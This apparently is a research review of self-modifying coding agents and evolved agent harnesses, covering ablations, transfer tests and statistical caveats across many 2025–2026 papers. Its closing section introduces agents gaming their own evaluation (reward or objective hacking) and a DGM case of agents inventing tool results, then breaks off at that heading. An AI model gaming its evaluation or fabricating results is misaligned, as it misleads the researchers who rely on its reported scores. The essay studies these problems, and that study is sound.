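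OpenAI has stopped using SWE-bench Verified and asked other developers to do the same. It recommends SWE-bench Pro, where it found fewer signs of memorisation and no model that could reproduce a complete fix from memory. Research on self-modifying agents has been slower to switch. *Mendel Gödel Machine*, from August 2026, includes SWE-bench Pro among its benchmarks but still runs most of its comparisons on the same 60 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 60 from Polyglot, which keeps its results comparable with those of earlier systems.

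## Do agents get better at improving themselves?

Zhang and colleagues argue that self-modification is itself a coding task, because the agent edits a repository to meet a written request. A version that has become better at fixing Django should therefore also be better at editing its own code, and the gains should compound over generations. The DGM experiments test only part of this assumption.

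A rising score doesn't show that the assumption holds, because the score would also rise if one unchanging agent kept proposing edits and the search kept the good ones. A proper test changes only the agent that does the editing. For example, the base agent and an evolved agent could each edit the same harness many times, with the same model and budget, and the one whose edited versions score higher would be the better improver. Showing that improvements compound requires further evidence. Each improvement would have to make the next one larger or cheaper, so the gain per round or per dollar should hold steady or grow as the search goes on.

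### DGM with parts removed

Zhang and colleagues compared the full DGM with three reduced versions. All of them started from the same base agent, which scored 20.0% on SWE-bench and 14.0% on the Polyglot exercises.

| Set-up | Which agent edits which code | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full DGM | A parent drawn from the archive edits itself | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Fixed modifying agent | The base agent edits a parent drawn from the archive | 39.0% | 28.0% |
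| Always the best | The best version so far edits itself | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| No archive | The latest working version edits itself | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The best test of whether agents get better at improving themselves compares the full system with a version in which the agent doing the editing never improves. That version gained 19 points on SWE-bench and the full system gained 30, so at most 11 of the 30 points come from agents getting better at editing themselves. On Polyglot, at most 10 of the 24 points gained come from this.

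Without the archive, self-editing barely improved the agents. Each working version replaced the one before it, so a bad edit hampered every later version. The search that always edited its best version did no better than the one with the fixed modifying agent, even though its agents could become better at editing. Here, keeping a varied archive mattered about as much as letting agents edit themselves.

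The most direct measure of editing skill is the share of new versions that could still edit code. In the full system, 41 of the 80 new versions per run could (51.3%). When the modifying agent was kept fixed, and when the archive was removed, the number was 26 in each case (32.5%).

The rebuilt editor could explain much of this difference. The base agent's editor overwrites whole files, so one careless edit to its own harness can leave the child agent unable to run. The rebuilt editor replaces strings instead, which makes such failures less likely. If this is the reason, most of the improvement in self-editing came from one tool, and an agent that started with a good editor would have had that advantage from the beginning.

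The full DGM run on SWE-bench cost about $22,000, while the runs with a fixed modifying agent or no archive cost about $10,000 each. The full run cost more partly because more of its child agents worked and needed testing, and because better agents cost more to run. For $22,000, the search with the fixed modifying agent could have run roughly twice as long, but its gains tapered off early, so it might still not have caught up with the full DGM.

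Zhang and colleagues report repeated runs only for the full system on Polyglot. The SWE-bench results in the table and the Polyglot results of the reduced versions each come from a single run. The 11-point gap on SWE-bench is about twice its standard error if both agents were tested on all 200 tasks. The 10-point gap on Polyglot is five exercises out of 50, or about one standard error. These standard errors account for chance in testing but not in the search, where one run may find a good editor early and another may never find one.

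The Polyglot result is also odd given DGM's reasoning that better coding agents are better at modifying themselves. The agents there solved exercises with o3-mini but edited their own code with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When Zhang and colleagues ran the best Polyglot harness with Claude, it solved 33.3% of the full benchmark, compared with 32.0% for the base agent. The evolved harness barely improved Claude's coding, so it shouldn't have made Claude much better at self-modification either. Either the 10-point gap is partly luck, or the new tools help with editing a codebase but hardly at all with short exercises.

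### Judging a version by its descendants

Wang and colleagues, who built the Huxley-Gödel Machine (HGM), suspect that benchmark scores are a poor guide to which version should edit itself next. A high-scoring version may produce weak descendants, while a mediocre one may have code that is easy to build on. They therefore judge a version by its clade, a biological term for an ancestor and all its descendants. The "Huxley" in the system's name refers to the biologist Julian Huxley.

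They define a version's clade-metaproductivity (CMP) as the score that the best member of its clade can be expected to have when the search ends:

CMP(a) = E[ highest score in the clade of a at the end of the search ]

They prove that knowing the exact CMP would be enough to reproduce the choices of Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, under some strong assumptions. Only the final agent's score counts, tests are repeatable, proofs are free, and each self-modification uses one unit of the budget. In practice nobody knows the CMP, so HGM estimates it from the results so far:

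estimated CMP(a) = tasks solved in the clade / tasks attempted in the clade

The proof doesn't cover the estimate. The estimate averages past results, while the definition concerns the best future version. HGM narrows this gap by testing strong versions more often, which gives them more weight in the average.

DGM tests each child on a whole batch of tasks as soon as it exists. HGM handles editing and testing as separate steps, and tests one version on one task at a time:

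```
repeat until the budget of task attempts runs out:
    if the number of versions ≤ (task attempts so far)^0.6:
        draw a random number for each version from its clade's results
        the version with the highest number edits a copy of its own code
    else:
        draw a random number for each version from its own results
        the version with the highest number attempts one more task
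```

Each random number comes from a beta distribution, Beta(τ(1 + solved), τ(1 + failed)), a curve between 0 and 1 that centres near the share of tasks solved and narrows as results accumulate. A version with few results can therefore draw a high number by luck, which gives it a chance to collect more results. The factor τ is the total budget divided by the remaining budget. It starts at 1 and reaches 10 when a tenth of the budget is left, so the draws cluster more tightly around the averages and HGM explores less towards the end.

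Suppose the archive holds five versions, each tested on ten tasks. A is the base agent, B and C are its children, D is a child of B, and E is a child of C.

| Version | Own result | Clade | Clade result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 of 10 | A, B, C, D, E | 24 of 50 (48%) |
| B | 7 of 10 | B, D | 9 of 20 (45%) |
| C | 5 of 10 | C, E | 11 of 20 (55%) |
| D | 2 of 10 | D | 2 of 10 (20%) |
| E | 6 of 10 | E | 6 of 10 (60%) |

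After 50 attempts, the archive is smaller than 50^0.6 (about 10.5), so HGM creates a new version. A search that follows the highest score would have B edit itself again. HGM takes B's weak child into account and favours E, whose number would be higher than B's about three times in four at τ = 1.

Suppose E wins and produces F. Once the archive has more than 10 versions, HGM goes back to testing. If F then solves its first task, the result counts for F and all its ancestors, so E's clade rises to 7 of 11, C's to 12 of 21 and A's to 25 of 51. B's clade stays the same.

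At the end, HGM compares versions by the value that each one's true success rate should exceed with 99% probability, rather than by their raw scores. This value is about 0.32 for a version that solved three out of three tasks and about 0.52 for one that solved 40 out of 60. This protects against choosing a version that was merely lucky on a few tasks.

### How well HGM's predictions hold up

HGM's best version solved two more of the 60 SWE-bench tasks than DGM's did. On Polyglot, HGM scored 30.5%, DGM 27.1% and SICA 25.4%. All three started at 20.3%. These percentages fit a set of 59 exercises, so HGM's lead over DGM would be two exercises there as well. Wang and colleagues give one score per system, without repeated runs, so a lead of two tasks could easily be luck.

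HGM's time savings are clearer. The Polyglot search took 347 hours of allocated processor time with HGM, 572 with SICA and 2,385 with DGM. But HGM also starts a new job as soon as a processor is free, which saves time regardless of how well it predicts which versions are promising. Wang and colleagues spent about $5,000 on their experiments with all three systems.

Wang and colleagues tested the predictions themselves on the finished search trees. They measured how well the number each system uses to judge a version correlated with the best score among that version's descendants. For SICA and DGM, that number is the version's own score. For HGM, it is the clade result, calculated without the version itself and without the branch that contains the best descendant, since including them would build the answer into the prediction.

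| What predicts the best descendant | SWE-bench, weighted | SWE-bench, unweighted | Polyglot, weighted | Polyglot, unweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own score (SICA) | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Own score (DGM) | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| Clade result (HGM) | 0.78 | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.87 |

The weighted figures count predictions based on more tests more heavily. A version's own score correlates at most 0.44 with its best descendant's score, so it accounts for less than a fifth of the variation. This casts some doubt on the assumption that agents that are better at coding are also better at improving themselves.

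Part of the weakness may be noise, though. Scores on a few dozen tasks are unreliable, so they predict badly even if the real skill matters a great deal. A clade result pools more tests and so is less noisy. The systems also seem to have been compared on their own search trees, which differ in size and shape, and the unweighted advantage on SWE-bench is small.

A strong clade also doesn't prove that its founder is good at self-modification. Children inherit their parent's code, so they may score well because they started with a good editor. HGM finds promising starting points, which helps the search but doesn't show whether the agents get better at improving themselves.

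Some of HGM's agents changed how they edit themselves. One agent rewrote its harness so that a single request triggered several rounds of self-modification. Many others saved their changes as patch files in their own codebase, and later patches recorded changes to earlier ones. Wang and colleagues think this record might encourage long-term improvement, but they found it "mind-bending" to read.

### Sharing discoveries between branches

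In both DGM and HGM, a useful tool stays in the branch that invented it. If one branch builds a better editor and another builds a better test runner, no version has both unless a branch reinvents the tool it lacks. *Group-Evolving Agents* (Weng, Antoniades et al., 2026) introduces a system, GEA, that lets branches share improvements. GEA picks two parents per round, and each parent sees the other's code changes and the record and outcome of one task the other failed. OpenAI's o1 turns this shared material into instructions, and each parent then edits its own code.

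GEA ranks possible parents by score × √novelty. Novelty measures how much the set of tasks a version solves differs from the sets solved by the four most similar versions. This gives a modest advantage to versions that solve unusual tasks.

Weng and colleagues compared GEA with their own implementation of DGM, and let both create 60 versions on SWE-bench. They report that GEA scored 71.0% and DGM scored 56.7%. On Polyglot, GEA scored 88.3% and DGM scored 68.3%. A full SWE-bench run cost about $13,000 with either method.

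The two headline scores in the SWE-bench comparison, 56.7% and 71.0%, seem to come from different sets of tasks. A score of 56.7% is 34 out of 60 tasks and is impossible on 500, while 71.0% is 355 out of 500 and is impossible on 60. The third-best and fifth-best versions have scores that do fit 60 tasks, 63.3% and 58.3% for GEA and 48.3% and 45.0% for DGM. GEA still looks better by about 13 to 15 points, but as far as the reported scores show, the search again ran once for each method.

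The rise from 20.0% to 71.0% is even harder to interpret. To save money, Weng and colleagues used Claude Haiku 4.5 for the first two-thirds of each SWE-bench run and the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.5 for the rest. Both methods got the same upgrade, so it doesn't bias the comparison between them, but some of the 51-point gain comes from the stronger model.

The evidence on how GEA works is more informative. Weng and colleagues found nine useful tool functions in the searches. GEA's best agent had eight of them, and five of those came from different parents. DGM's best agent had five, and the other four existed only in branches that didn't lead to it.

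GEA needed 1.4 rounds on average to repair bugs inserted into the harness of a randomly chosen agent, while DGM needed 5.0. But GEA's broken agent worked alongside a relative without the bug and could consult that relative's material.

GEA therefore shows that a better improvement procedure can speed up the search, but Weng and colleagues designed that procedure, and the agents had no control over it.

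### Letting agents edit the improvement procedure

*Hyperagents* gives the agents that control, including over the diagnosis step, which o1 performs in DGM. Its system, DGM-Hyperagents (DGM-H), combines two agents in one editable program. The task agent does the work that the benchmark scores. The meta agent edits the program, including its own part, and has access to earlier evaluation results and the number of rounds remaining.

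Zhang and colleagues ran DGM-H five times on Polyglot, using the same models and number of rounds (80) as DGM. The median score rose from 14.0% to 34.0% on the 50 search exercises and from 8.4% to 26.7% on the full benchmark. DGM had finished at 38.0% on the search exercises and 30.7% on the full benchmark. The meta agent matched or came close to a diagnosis step that people had designed for coding, but didn't surpass it.

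They then tried two other kinds of task in a single run. In paper review, the agent reads a machine learning paper and predicts whether a conference accepted it. In robot reward design, it writes a reward function, the code that scores a simulated four-legged robot's behaviour during training. The agents practised by writing a reward for walking forward, and in the final test they had to write one for raising the robot's body as high as possible. The table gives the median of five runs on the test tasks, with 95% confidence intervals.

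| System | Paper review | Robot reward design |
|---|---|---|
| Initial agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| DGM-H | 0.710 (0.590–0.750) | 0.372 (0.355–0.436) |
| DGM-H, fixed meta agent | 0.0 (0.0–0.130) | 0.213 (0.180–0.348) |
| DGM-H, no archive | 0.0 (0.0–0.560) | 0.116 (0.0–0.348) |
| DGM | 0.0 (0.0–0.510) | 0.0 (0.0–0.090) |
| DGM, diagnosis rewritten by hand | 0.590 (0.570–0.650) | 0.348 (0.305–0.385) |
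| Existing human-made solution | 0.630 | 0.348 |

The initial agent's scores in paper review were zero because it gave its answers in a format that the scoring program couldn't read. An agent that accepted every paper and answered in the right format would score about 0.5, so 0.710 is a much smaller achievement than the rise from zero suggests.

In the typical run, the fixed meta agent failed to correct the answer format in 100 rounds, while the self-editing agent corrected it and went on to do better. But the fixed agent is a weak baseline, because it starts with little more than an instruction to modify any part of the codebase. DGM with a hand-written diagnosis step did nearly as well as DGM-H, and the difference wasn't statistically significant.

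The wide intervals are also a reason for caution about DGM's single-run comparisons. Without an archive, some DGM-H runs ended at zero on paper review and others above 0.5, so one run of a system with a component removed can be badly misleading.

### What the meta agent changed in itself

The meta agent added code that reads earlier evaluation results and reports the success rate and recent errors before each edit. It built a tracker that stores every version's score and compares the average of the last five rounds with the average of the five before. It also wrote itself advice to make fundamental changes while more than five rounds remained and safe bug fixes in the last two.

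Another addition checks whether the task agent gives nearly the same answer every time. In paper review, this check flagged a version that accepted 99% of papers and was right 49% of the time. A later version was right 63% of the time.

One notable addition is a memory file that carries notes from one round to the next. In one note, the agent recorded that version 55 had the best accuracy, at 63%, but was too harsh, while version 64 was more balanced, at 61%, and suggested combining the two. After version 66 accepted 94% of papers and its accuracy fell to 52%, the agent concluded that words such as "fair" had made the reviewer too lenient, and it wrote explicit grounds for rejection.

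These notes are sensible, but they treat small differences in score as real. On 100 papers, the standard error of a 63% score is almost five points, so the gap between versions 55 and 64 could easily be chance. The fall to 52% is a better reason to change something. The meta agent's tracker doesn't account for noise in the scores, and storing explanations for random differences could mislead later versions.

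In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues let the agents rewrite the rule for choosing parents, starting from random choice. In every run, the agents soon adopted a version of a standard method that adds a bonus for options not tried often. The average test score across the two domains was 0.428 with random choice, 0.491 with the agents' own rule and 0.532 with the hand-written rule. None of the differences was statistically significant.

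### Does the skill carry over to a new domain?

To separate skill at improving agents from skill at the tasks, Zhang and colleagues took meta agents from the finished runs and gave them an unfamiliar job. They had to build a task agent that grades solutions to problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, in agreement with human experts. Each meta agent stayed frozen and had 50 rounds. The measure, called improvement@50, is

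imp@50 = test score of the best new task agent − test score of the starting task agent

The best agent is the one with the highest score on a separate validation set, so the test tasks play no part in the choice. The version transferred from each run is the one whose descendants improved most over it, with gains counting less the more generations they took. This is close to HGM's idea of judging a version by its clade.

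The initial meta agent and the agents from the DGM runs with hand-written diagnosis each achieved a median improvement of 0.0. The transferred hyperagents achieved 0.630, although their task agents had also started at zero in the new domain.

Zhang and colleagues then transferred the two parts of the hyperagent separately:

| What they transferred | imp@50 in each of five runs | Median |
|---|---|---|
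| Neither part | 0.00, 0.01, 0.00, 0.00, 0.13 | 0.00 |
| Task agent only | 0.56, 0.10, 0.00, 0.00, 0.19 | 0.10 |
| Meta agent only | 0.66, 0.63, 0.57, 0.55, 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Both parts | 0.63, 0.63, 0.60, 0.54, 0.63 | 0.63 |

This comes close to the ideal test because only the meta agent changes, while the starting task agent, the model and the number of rounds stay the same. All ten runs with a transferred meta agent gained at least 0.54. Without one, a single run out of ten gained 0.56 and the other nine gained less than 0.2. This is the strongest evidence so far that an agent can become better at improving agents. The transferred agents learned this skill from work on conference papers and robots, not mathematics.

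The test gives less evidence about how far the skill goes. As in paper review, the starting grader failed because its answers were in the wrong format, and a meta agent that has learned to read evaluation results is well placed to notice that. Much of the 0.63 may come from fixing the format. The experiment also lacks a comparison with a meta agent whose instructions a person wrote for mathematics grading, so it shows improvement over a very simple starting point but not over good human engineering.

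### Do the gains compound?

Zhang and colleagues also let the hyperagents keep editing themselves in the new domain for 200 rounds. Those that started with transferred improvements reached a median of 0.640, compared with 0.610 for those that started from scratch, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. The agents with transferred improvements improved faster at first, but the others had nearly caught up by the end.

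If gains compounded, the agents with a head start should have pulled further ahead. The frozen meta agents had also reached 0.630 after 50 rounds. Another 150 rounds, with the freedom to improve the improvement procedure, raised the median by only one point. Zhang and colleagues report that progress levels off within a few hundred rounds and suggest that the fixed tasks may be why.

DGM-H improved on ProofAutoGrader, a strong grader built by humans. Starting from that grader and a transferred meta agent, it raised the score on the test tasks from 0.670 to 0.700. On the complete benchmark, accuracy rose from 56.1% to 60.1%. The gain is useful but modest for 200 rounds.

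The coding results also show shrinking gains. Weng and colleagues list seven changes behind GEA's best agent. The first four added 10, 10, 22 and 10 points, and the last three added 1, 5 and 2. If the list is in chronological order, most of the benefit came early. DGM had gained about 20 points by the time it had a precise editor, and it gained 10 more in the rest of its run.

Agents may still be getting better at self-modification even as their gains shrink, because they solve the easy problems first and the remaining benchmark tasks are harder. Measuring progress by rounds also leaves out computation, and an evolved agent may use many more model calls per round than the first one. Zhang and colleagues didn't match the computation between methods, and they state that their results "do not yet establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement".

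## Do self-written tools keep their value when the model or the task changes?

A harness that an agent evolved with one model on one benchmark may not help another model, or the same model on other work. To test this, researchers freeze the evolved harness, swap the model or the tasks, and compare its score with the starting harness's score under the same conditions. In most of these tests, a self-written tool helps where the agent would otherwise run into the problem that the tool solves, and elsewhere it has little effect or does some harm.

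### DGM's harnesses with other models

Zhang and colleagues ran the best harness from each DGM search with two models that had not solved the tasks during that search.

| Benchmark | Model | Base agent | Evolved agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, 200 tasks | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (search model) | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| SWE-bench, 200 tasks | o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| SWE-bench, 200 tasks | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
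| Polyglot, 225 exercises | o3-mini (search model) | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| Polyglot, 225 exercises | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0% | 33.3% |
| Polyglot, 225 exercises | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% |

The paper concludes from both benchmarks that the improvements generalise across models. The SWE-bench results support this. On Polyglot, however, each Claude model solved only about three more of the 225 exercises, which could easily be luck, whereas o3-mini had solved 37 more.

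The base agent's scores suggest why. On SWE-bench, all three models solved about a fifth of the tasks with the base agent, so the harness was limiting all of them and a better one could help any of them. On Polyglot, the base agent limited o3-mini but apparently not Claude. The evolved harness raised o3-mini to roughly the level Claude had reached with the base agent.

The gain of 40.5 points for Claude 3.7 Sonnet also looks smaller next to human-built harnesses. *Beyond the Model* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists the model's scores on the public SWE-bench Verified leaderboard as 52.8% with mini-SWE-agent, 62.4% with SWE-agent and 66.4% with OpenHands. The comparison is rough because DGM's 59.5% comes from only 200 of the 500 tasks, but it puts the evolved harness a little above the minimal one and below the two larger ones.

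o3-mini gained a third as much as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, perhaps because Claude's training had already included this type of editor.

### Other benchmarks and languages

Zhang and colleagues also tested each harness on the other benchmark. The harness evolved on SWE-bench solved 28.9% of Polyglot exercises, compared with 14.2% for the base agent and 30.7% for the harness evolved on Polyglot. The harness evolved on Polyglot therefore solved only four more exercises than the one evolved on SWE-bench.

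Little carried over from Polyglot to SWE-bench. The harness evolved on Polyglot solved 24.5% of the SWE-bench tasks and the base agent solved 20.0%, a difference of nine tasks out of 200, or about one standard error. Zhang and colleagues describe the gains as consistent in both directions and attribute them to general skill, but only the result on Polyglot is strong enough to support that.

The weak result is surprising, because the Polyglot agent's editor could also view a range of lines and replace text. With those features, node 24 had scored 40.5% on SWE-bench. Perhaps the editor contributed less to that score than it seems, and the retry after an empty patch more. Other parts of the Polyglot harness may also have hurt its performance. It still had the command for overwriting a whole file, and its retry loop was designed for the test output of short exercises.

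Another DGM search used only the Python exercises in Polyglot. The resulting agent did slightly better on Python than the agent evolved on all six languages. On the other five languages, it did slightly worse than that agent but much better than the base agent and Aider. An editor that replaces text works the same way in Rust as in Python, so one would expect it to carry over.

### Why strong agents are harder to improve

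On AIME and GPQA Diamond, SICA's complete agent averaged about seven points below the o3-mini model it contained. Robeyns and colleagues call this saturation, meaning that the harness adds little when the model already performs well alone. They hope that training models and agent systems together will make better use of both.

Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TransHarness*, a different team from the one behind Live-SWE-agent, give a formula for the general problem. Let *p* be the share of tasks that the old harness solves, *r* the share of its failures that the new harness repairs, and *q* the share of its successes that the new harness breaks. The score then changes by

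change = (1 − p) · r − p · q

Suppose a new harness repairs 40% of failures and breaks 10% of successes. If the old harness solved 20% of the tasks, the score rises by 32 − 2 = 30 points. If it solved 80%, the new harness gains 8 points and loses 8, so the score stays the same. A strong agent therefore needs a harness that rarely breaks tasks the agent already solves.

Xia and colleagues tested this with four methods of evolving a harness. Each method started from mini-SWE-agent and a recent DeepSeek model, and learned from runs on the same 100 SWE-bench Pro tasks. They then froze the evolved harnesses and tested them on DeepSWE, a set of 113 long programming tasks from other repositories, where the unmodified harness scored 73.2%. The table gives the changes in percentage points of all runs.

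| Method | Failures repaired | Successes broken | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-Harness | +12.7 | −16.8 | −4.1 |
| Self-Harness | +13.3 | −13.0 | +0.3 |
| RRSI | +11.5 | −11.2 | +0.3 |
| TransHarness | +13.0 | −9.7 | +3.2 |

Meta-Harness, which writes new harnesses from the code, scores and logs of earlier ones, gained 2.0 points on the tasks it learned from. On the new benchmark, it fixed about as many failed tasks as the other methods but caused more previously successful tasks to fail.

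Some of these repairs and breakages are luck. When Liu and Han (2026) reran unchanged set-ups on 45 hard tasks from SWE-bench Verified in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, typically 13% of the outcomes changed. If DeepSWE behaves similarly, luck could account for perhaps half of the repairs in the table. The 95% confidence interval for TransHarness's own gain runs from −2.4 to +8.8 points, so it may not have helped.

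To change the harness, TransHarness compares a successful and a failed run of the same task and derives a short piece of advice and a condition for showing it. For example, it asks the agent to recheck the requirements after the local tests pass. Instructions that are right for one task can be wrong for another, and when Xia and colleagues replaced the request to recheck with a fixed correction, the score fell to 65.5%, well below that of the unmodified harness.

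*Harmony Harness* (2026) reports the same weakness in Meta-Harness on two benchmarks for writing secure code. When moved from one benchmark to the other, Meta-Harness scored below the baseline in both directions, with 39.3 against 42.9 and 36.7 against 46.7. The system presented in *Harmony Harness* stores benchmark-specific fixes separately and loads only the general ones on a new benchmark. It scored 57.1 and 70.0 in the same two transfers.

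### When another agent edits the harness

Much of the 2026 work on evolving harnesses has a separate agent edit the harness, so the agent that solves the tasks does not strictly extend itself. In *Agentic Harness Engineering* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a Code Agent works on the tasks, an Agent Debugger condenses its logs into reports, and an Evolve Agent edits the Code Agent's harness. All three use GPT-5.4, but the Evolve Agent's own harness never changes.

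The starting harness had one tool, for running shell commands. Ten rounds of edits on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2 took about 32 hours and raised the score from 69.7% to 77.0%, a gain of six or seven tasks. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, scored 71.9%. The 77.0% is probably an overestimate, because it is the best result of ten rounds on the same tasks that guided the edits.

Lin and colleagues then added each part of the evolved harness to the starting one separately:

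| Harness | All 89 tasks | 30 hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Starting harness | 69.7% | 51.7% |
| Long-term memory added | 75.3% | 63.3% |
| Tools added | 73.0% | 46.7% |
| Middleware added | 71.9% | 50.0% |
| New system prompt added | 67.4% | 46.7% |
| All four | 77.0% | 53.3% |

The tool, a 1,364-line replacement for the shell command, searches files near each command and shows the model any requirements it finds. The memory consisted of 12 written lessons, and the middleware forced a final check before the agent could finish. Added separately, these three parts gained 11.1 points in total, but the full harness gained only 7.3. Lin and colleagues explain that several parts push the agent towards the same final checks, so together they waste steps on long tasks. Most of the differences are only a few tasks, so the ranking of the parts could change in another run.

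The frozen harness transferred better to other models than to other tasks. On SWE-bench Verified it scored 75.6%, up from 75.2% for the starting harness, a gain of two tasks out of 500, though it used 12% fewer tokens. On Terminal-Bench 2, it raised the scores of three models from other companies by 5.1 to 10.1 points. GPT-5.4 gained 7.3 points at the reasoning setting that Lin and colleagues had used in the search, but only 2.3 at a lower or a higher setting. They had fitted the step and time limits to that setting. The Terminal-Bench 2 tests reused the 89 tasks from the search, so they don't show that the harness would help other models with new work.

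*Object-Oriented Harness* (Li, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues, 2026) separates the roles further by having Claude Opus 4.8 write harnesses for Gemini 3.5 Flash, a smaller Google model that never edits them. Opus builds a family of harnesses, each a Python class that inherits from an earlier one and changes only what a certain group of tasks needs. Gemini first tries each new task with the basic harness. A third model, Claude Sonnet 5, then reads the log and either keeps the result or has Gemini start again with a specialised harness.

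Li and colleagues tested this on held-out tasks from three benchmarks, none of them mainly about programming:

| Benchmark | Basic harness | Agentic Harness Engineering | Object-Oriented Harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutomationBench (business workflows), partial credit | 61.6% | 64.2% | 77.4% |
| Workspace-Bench (office files), requirements met | 25.5% | 38.4% | 39.5% |
| Toolathlon-GYM (many applications), tasks solved | 31.2% | 36.2% | 37.5% |

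The large gain on AutomationBench depended on reading the log of the first attempt. Without the log, choosing among the same harnesses gained only 3.6 points over the basic harness. The second attempt does not explain the gain, because the basic harness's score did not rise when Li and colleagues gave it two or five attempts and had a model choose the best.

A further test used 49 tasks whose applications had not appeared in the search. The router chose the basic harness for all 49, so the family of harnesses used none of its specialised tools and scored the same as the basic harness. Meta-Harness, which has to use its evolved harness on every task, did worse than the basic one.

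### An agent that edits the harness it runs on

*Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (Xu, 2026) comes closer to strict self-extension than either system. A model in a single harness attempts 60 tasks from five benchmarks. The same model, running in a fresh session of that harness, then reads the complete logs and edits the harness. Xu accepts every new version that runs, without checking whether it scores higher. The starting harness has 49 lines.

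After five rounds, the harnesses that GPT-5.6 Sol and Z.ai's GLM-5.3 had written for themselves scored 5.0 and 5.3 points above the starting harness on held-out tasks. Both were about level with Codex and Claude Code, which engineers built for daily use. The smaller models from the same companies did worse. GLM-5.3-Flash gained 1.9 points, which could be luck, and GPT-5.6 Luna lost 9.2.

Luna's failure began with a rule for shortening long conversations. The rule sometimes deleted information the model still needed, which made runs longer. Luna attributed this to the model repeating useless attempts, and over three rounds it cut the history the harness kept from 480,000 characters to 48,000. In tasks with a simulated customer, this deleted the customer's requests, and the agent searched for them until time ran out.

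Xu also tested Sol's harness on five benchmarks not used in the search. It scored 12.5 points higher than the starting harness on average, but nearly all of the gain came from BrowseComp-Plus, where the agent answers questions by searching a large collection of documents. The starting harness put the full output of every search into the conversation, which exceeded the model's input limit and ended the run on 65 tasks. Sol had added a rule that truncates long output, and the score rose from 34% to 90%. The average gain on the other four benchmarks was 1.6 points, and the SWE-bench Verified score stayed at 78.0%.

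### Do harnesses matter less as models improve?

One view is that stronger models make elaborate harnesses unnecessary. In leaderboard results collected by Hu and colleagues, OpenHands led mini-SWE-agent by 13.6 points with Claude 3.7 Sonnet but by only 5.5 with Claude 4 Sonnet. They then ran ten Qwen and DeepSeek models on 300 SWE-bench Pro tasks with both mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode, a full product. OpenCode's lead shrank from about 6 points with the weakest Qwen model to 2.7 with the strongest. With the strongest DeepSeek model, the scores were 34.3% and 33.7%. Two-thirds of the tasks were still unsolved, so the lead can't have vanished for lack of room to improve, and the harness was apparently not what kept the model from solving the rest.

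Liu and Han found that the choice of harness made little difference, even with weaker models. They ran seven models in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode on SWE-bench Verified, and swapping the harness changed about as many outcomes as running the same harness again. Averaged over four models on about 445 tasks, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by 0.2 points. When they removed the file-editing tools from Claude Code, the number of the 45 hard tasks that Claude Opus 5 solved changed by at most one. A precise editor was DGM's most valuable discovery in 2025, but a strong model with a shell may hardly need one. However, 45 tasks may be too few to detect a difference of several points.

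*An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) reports that ready-made tools raised the scores of models that handled the shell poorly, while capable models solved more tasks at lower cost with the shell alone. Years of human work on a harness may not help either. In *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*, Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 35 successive releases of Qwen Code on 50 tasks with the model held fixed. The share of solved tasks did not rise significantly, while later releases used nearly twice as many tokens.

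The opposite view is that stronger models write better tools and get more out of them. Xu's results support this, since the stronger model of each pair gained more from its own edits. Hu and colleagues' results on ProgramBench also support it. In that benchmark, the agent writes a whole program from scratch and may need tens of thousands of lines. OpenCode didn't consistently help the weaker models, but it raised the scores of the strongest Qwen and DeepSeek models by 8.8 and 7.3 points over mini-SWE-agent. Adding only four file tools to mini-SWE-agent raised their scores by 4.6 and 3.5 points.

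Writing tools and using them may be separate skills, though. *Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit* (2026) reports that a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, wrote harness updates about as useful as those of Claude Opus 4.6. The models differed in how they used the updates, and weak models often failed to call on the new material or did not follow it once they had. This matches Live-SWE-agent, whose tool-making prompt sharply reduced GPT-5-Nano's score. It fits less well with Xu's finding that weaker models wrote worse harnesses, but Xu gave the models a larger task. Each had to find the causes of failure in 60 raw logs and could rewrite everything.

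A simple harness now does nearly as well as an elaborate one at fixing bugs in existing projects, a task that developers have used heavily to train and test models. Good tools still help on longer and less familiar tasks if the model is strong enough to use them.

A harness can also matter when a resource is scarce, whatever the task. *Same Model, Different Harness* tested a harness that shortens old tool results in a context window of only 20,480 tokens. It raised complete solutions from 43 to 72 out of 169 SWE-bench Verified tasks, and the paper reports gains with three other models without any adjustment. A person designed that harness, but agents often write the same kind of rule for themselves.

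Evidence is mixed on whether the harness changes how models rank. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) compared three models on 36 AI research tasks and found the same order in all three harness settings. In *Finding the Right Fit* (2026), Claude beat GPT on Terminal-Bench in OpenHands but lost to it in three other harnesses, by up to 30 points.

Some of the largest effects are specific to one pairing of model and harness. In Liu and Han's tests, OpenCode trailed the other two harnesses by 8 to 9 points with Qwen3.8-27B, probably because it did not ask the model to continue when a reply hit the length limit. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the 45 hard tasks. Costs also depend on the pairing. With GLM-5.3-Flash, Claude Code cost three to four times as much per task as OpenCode, without a detectable gain in solved tasks.

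## When has an agent gamed its own evaluation?

An agent games its evaluation when it changes its harness in a way that raises its score without making it any better at its work. Many researchers call this reward hacking. Zhang and colleagues call it objective hacking and connect it to Goodhart's law, which the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern put this way in 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

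The definition depends on results, not intentions, so an agent can game an evaluation by accident if a change inflates the score and the search keeps that change. Unlike a lucky score, a gamed one recurs when researchers repeat the test.

The best-documented case among agents that edit their own harness comes from a side experiment with DGM. The researchers were trying to stop the agents from making up results from tools they had never used.

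### Invented test results

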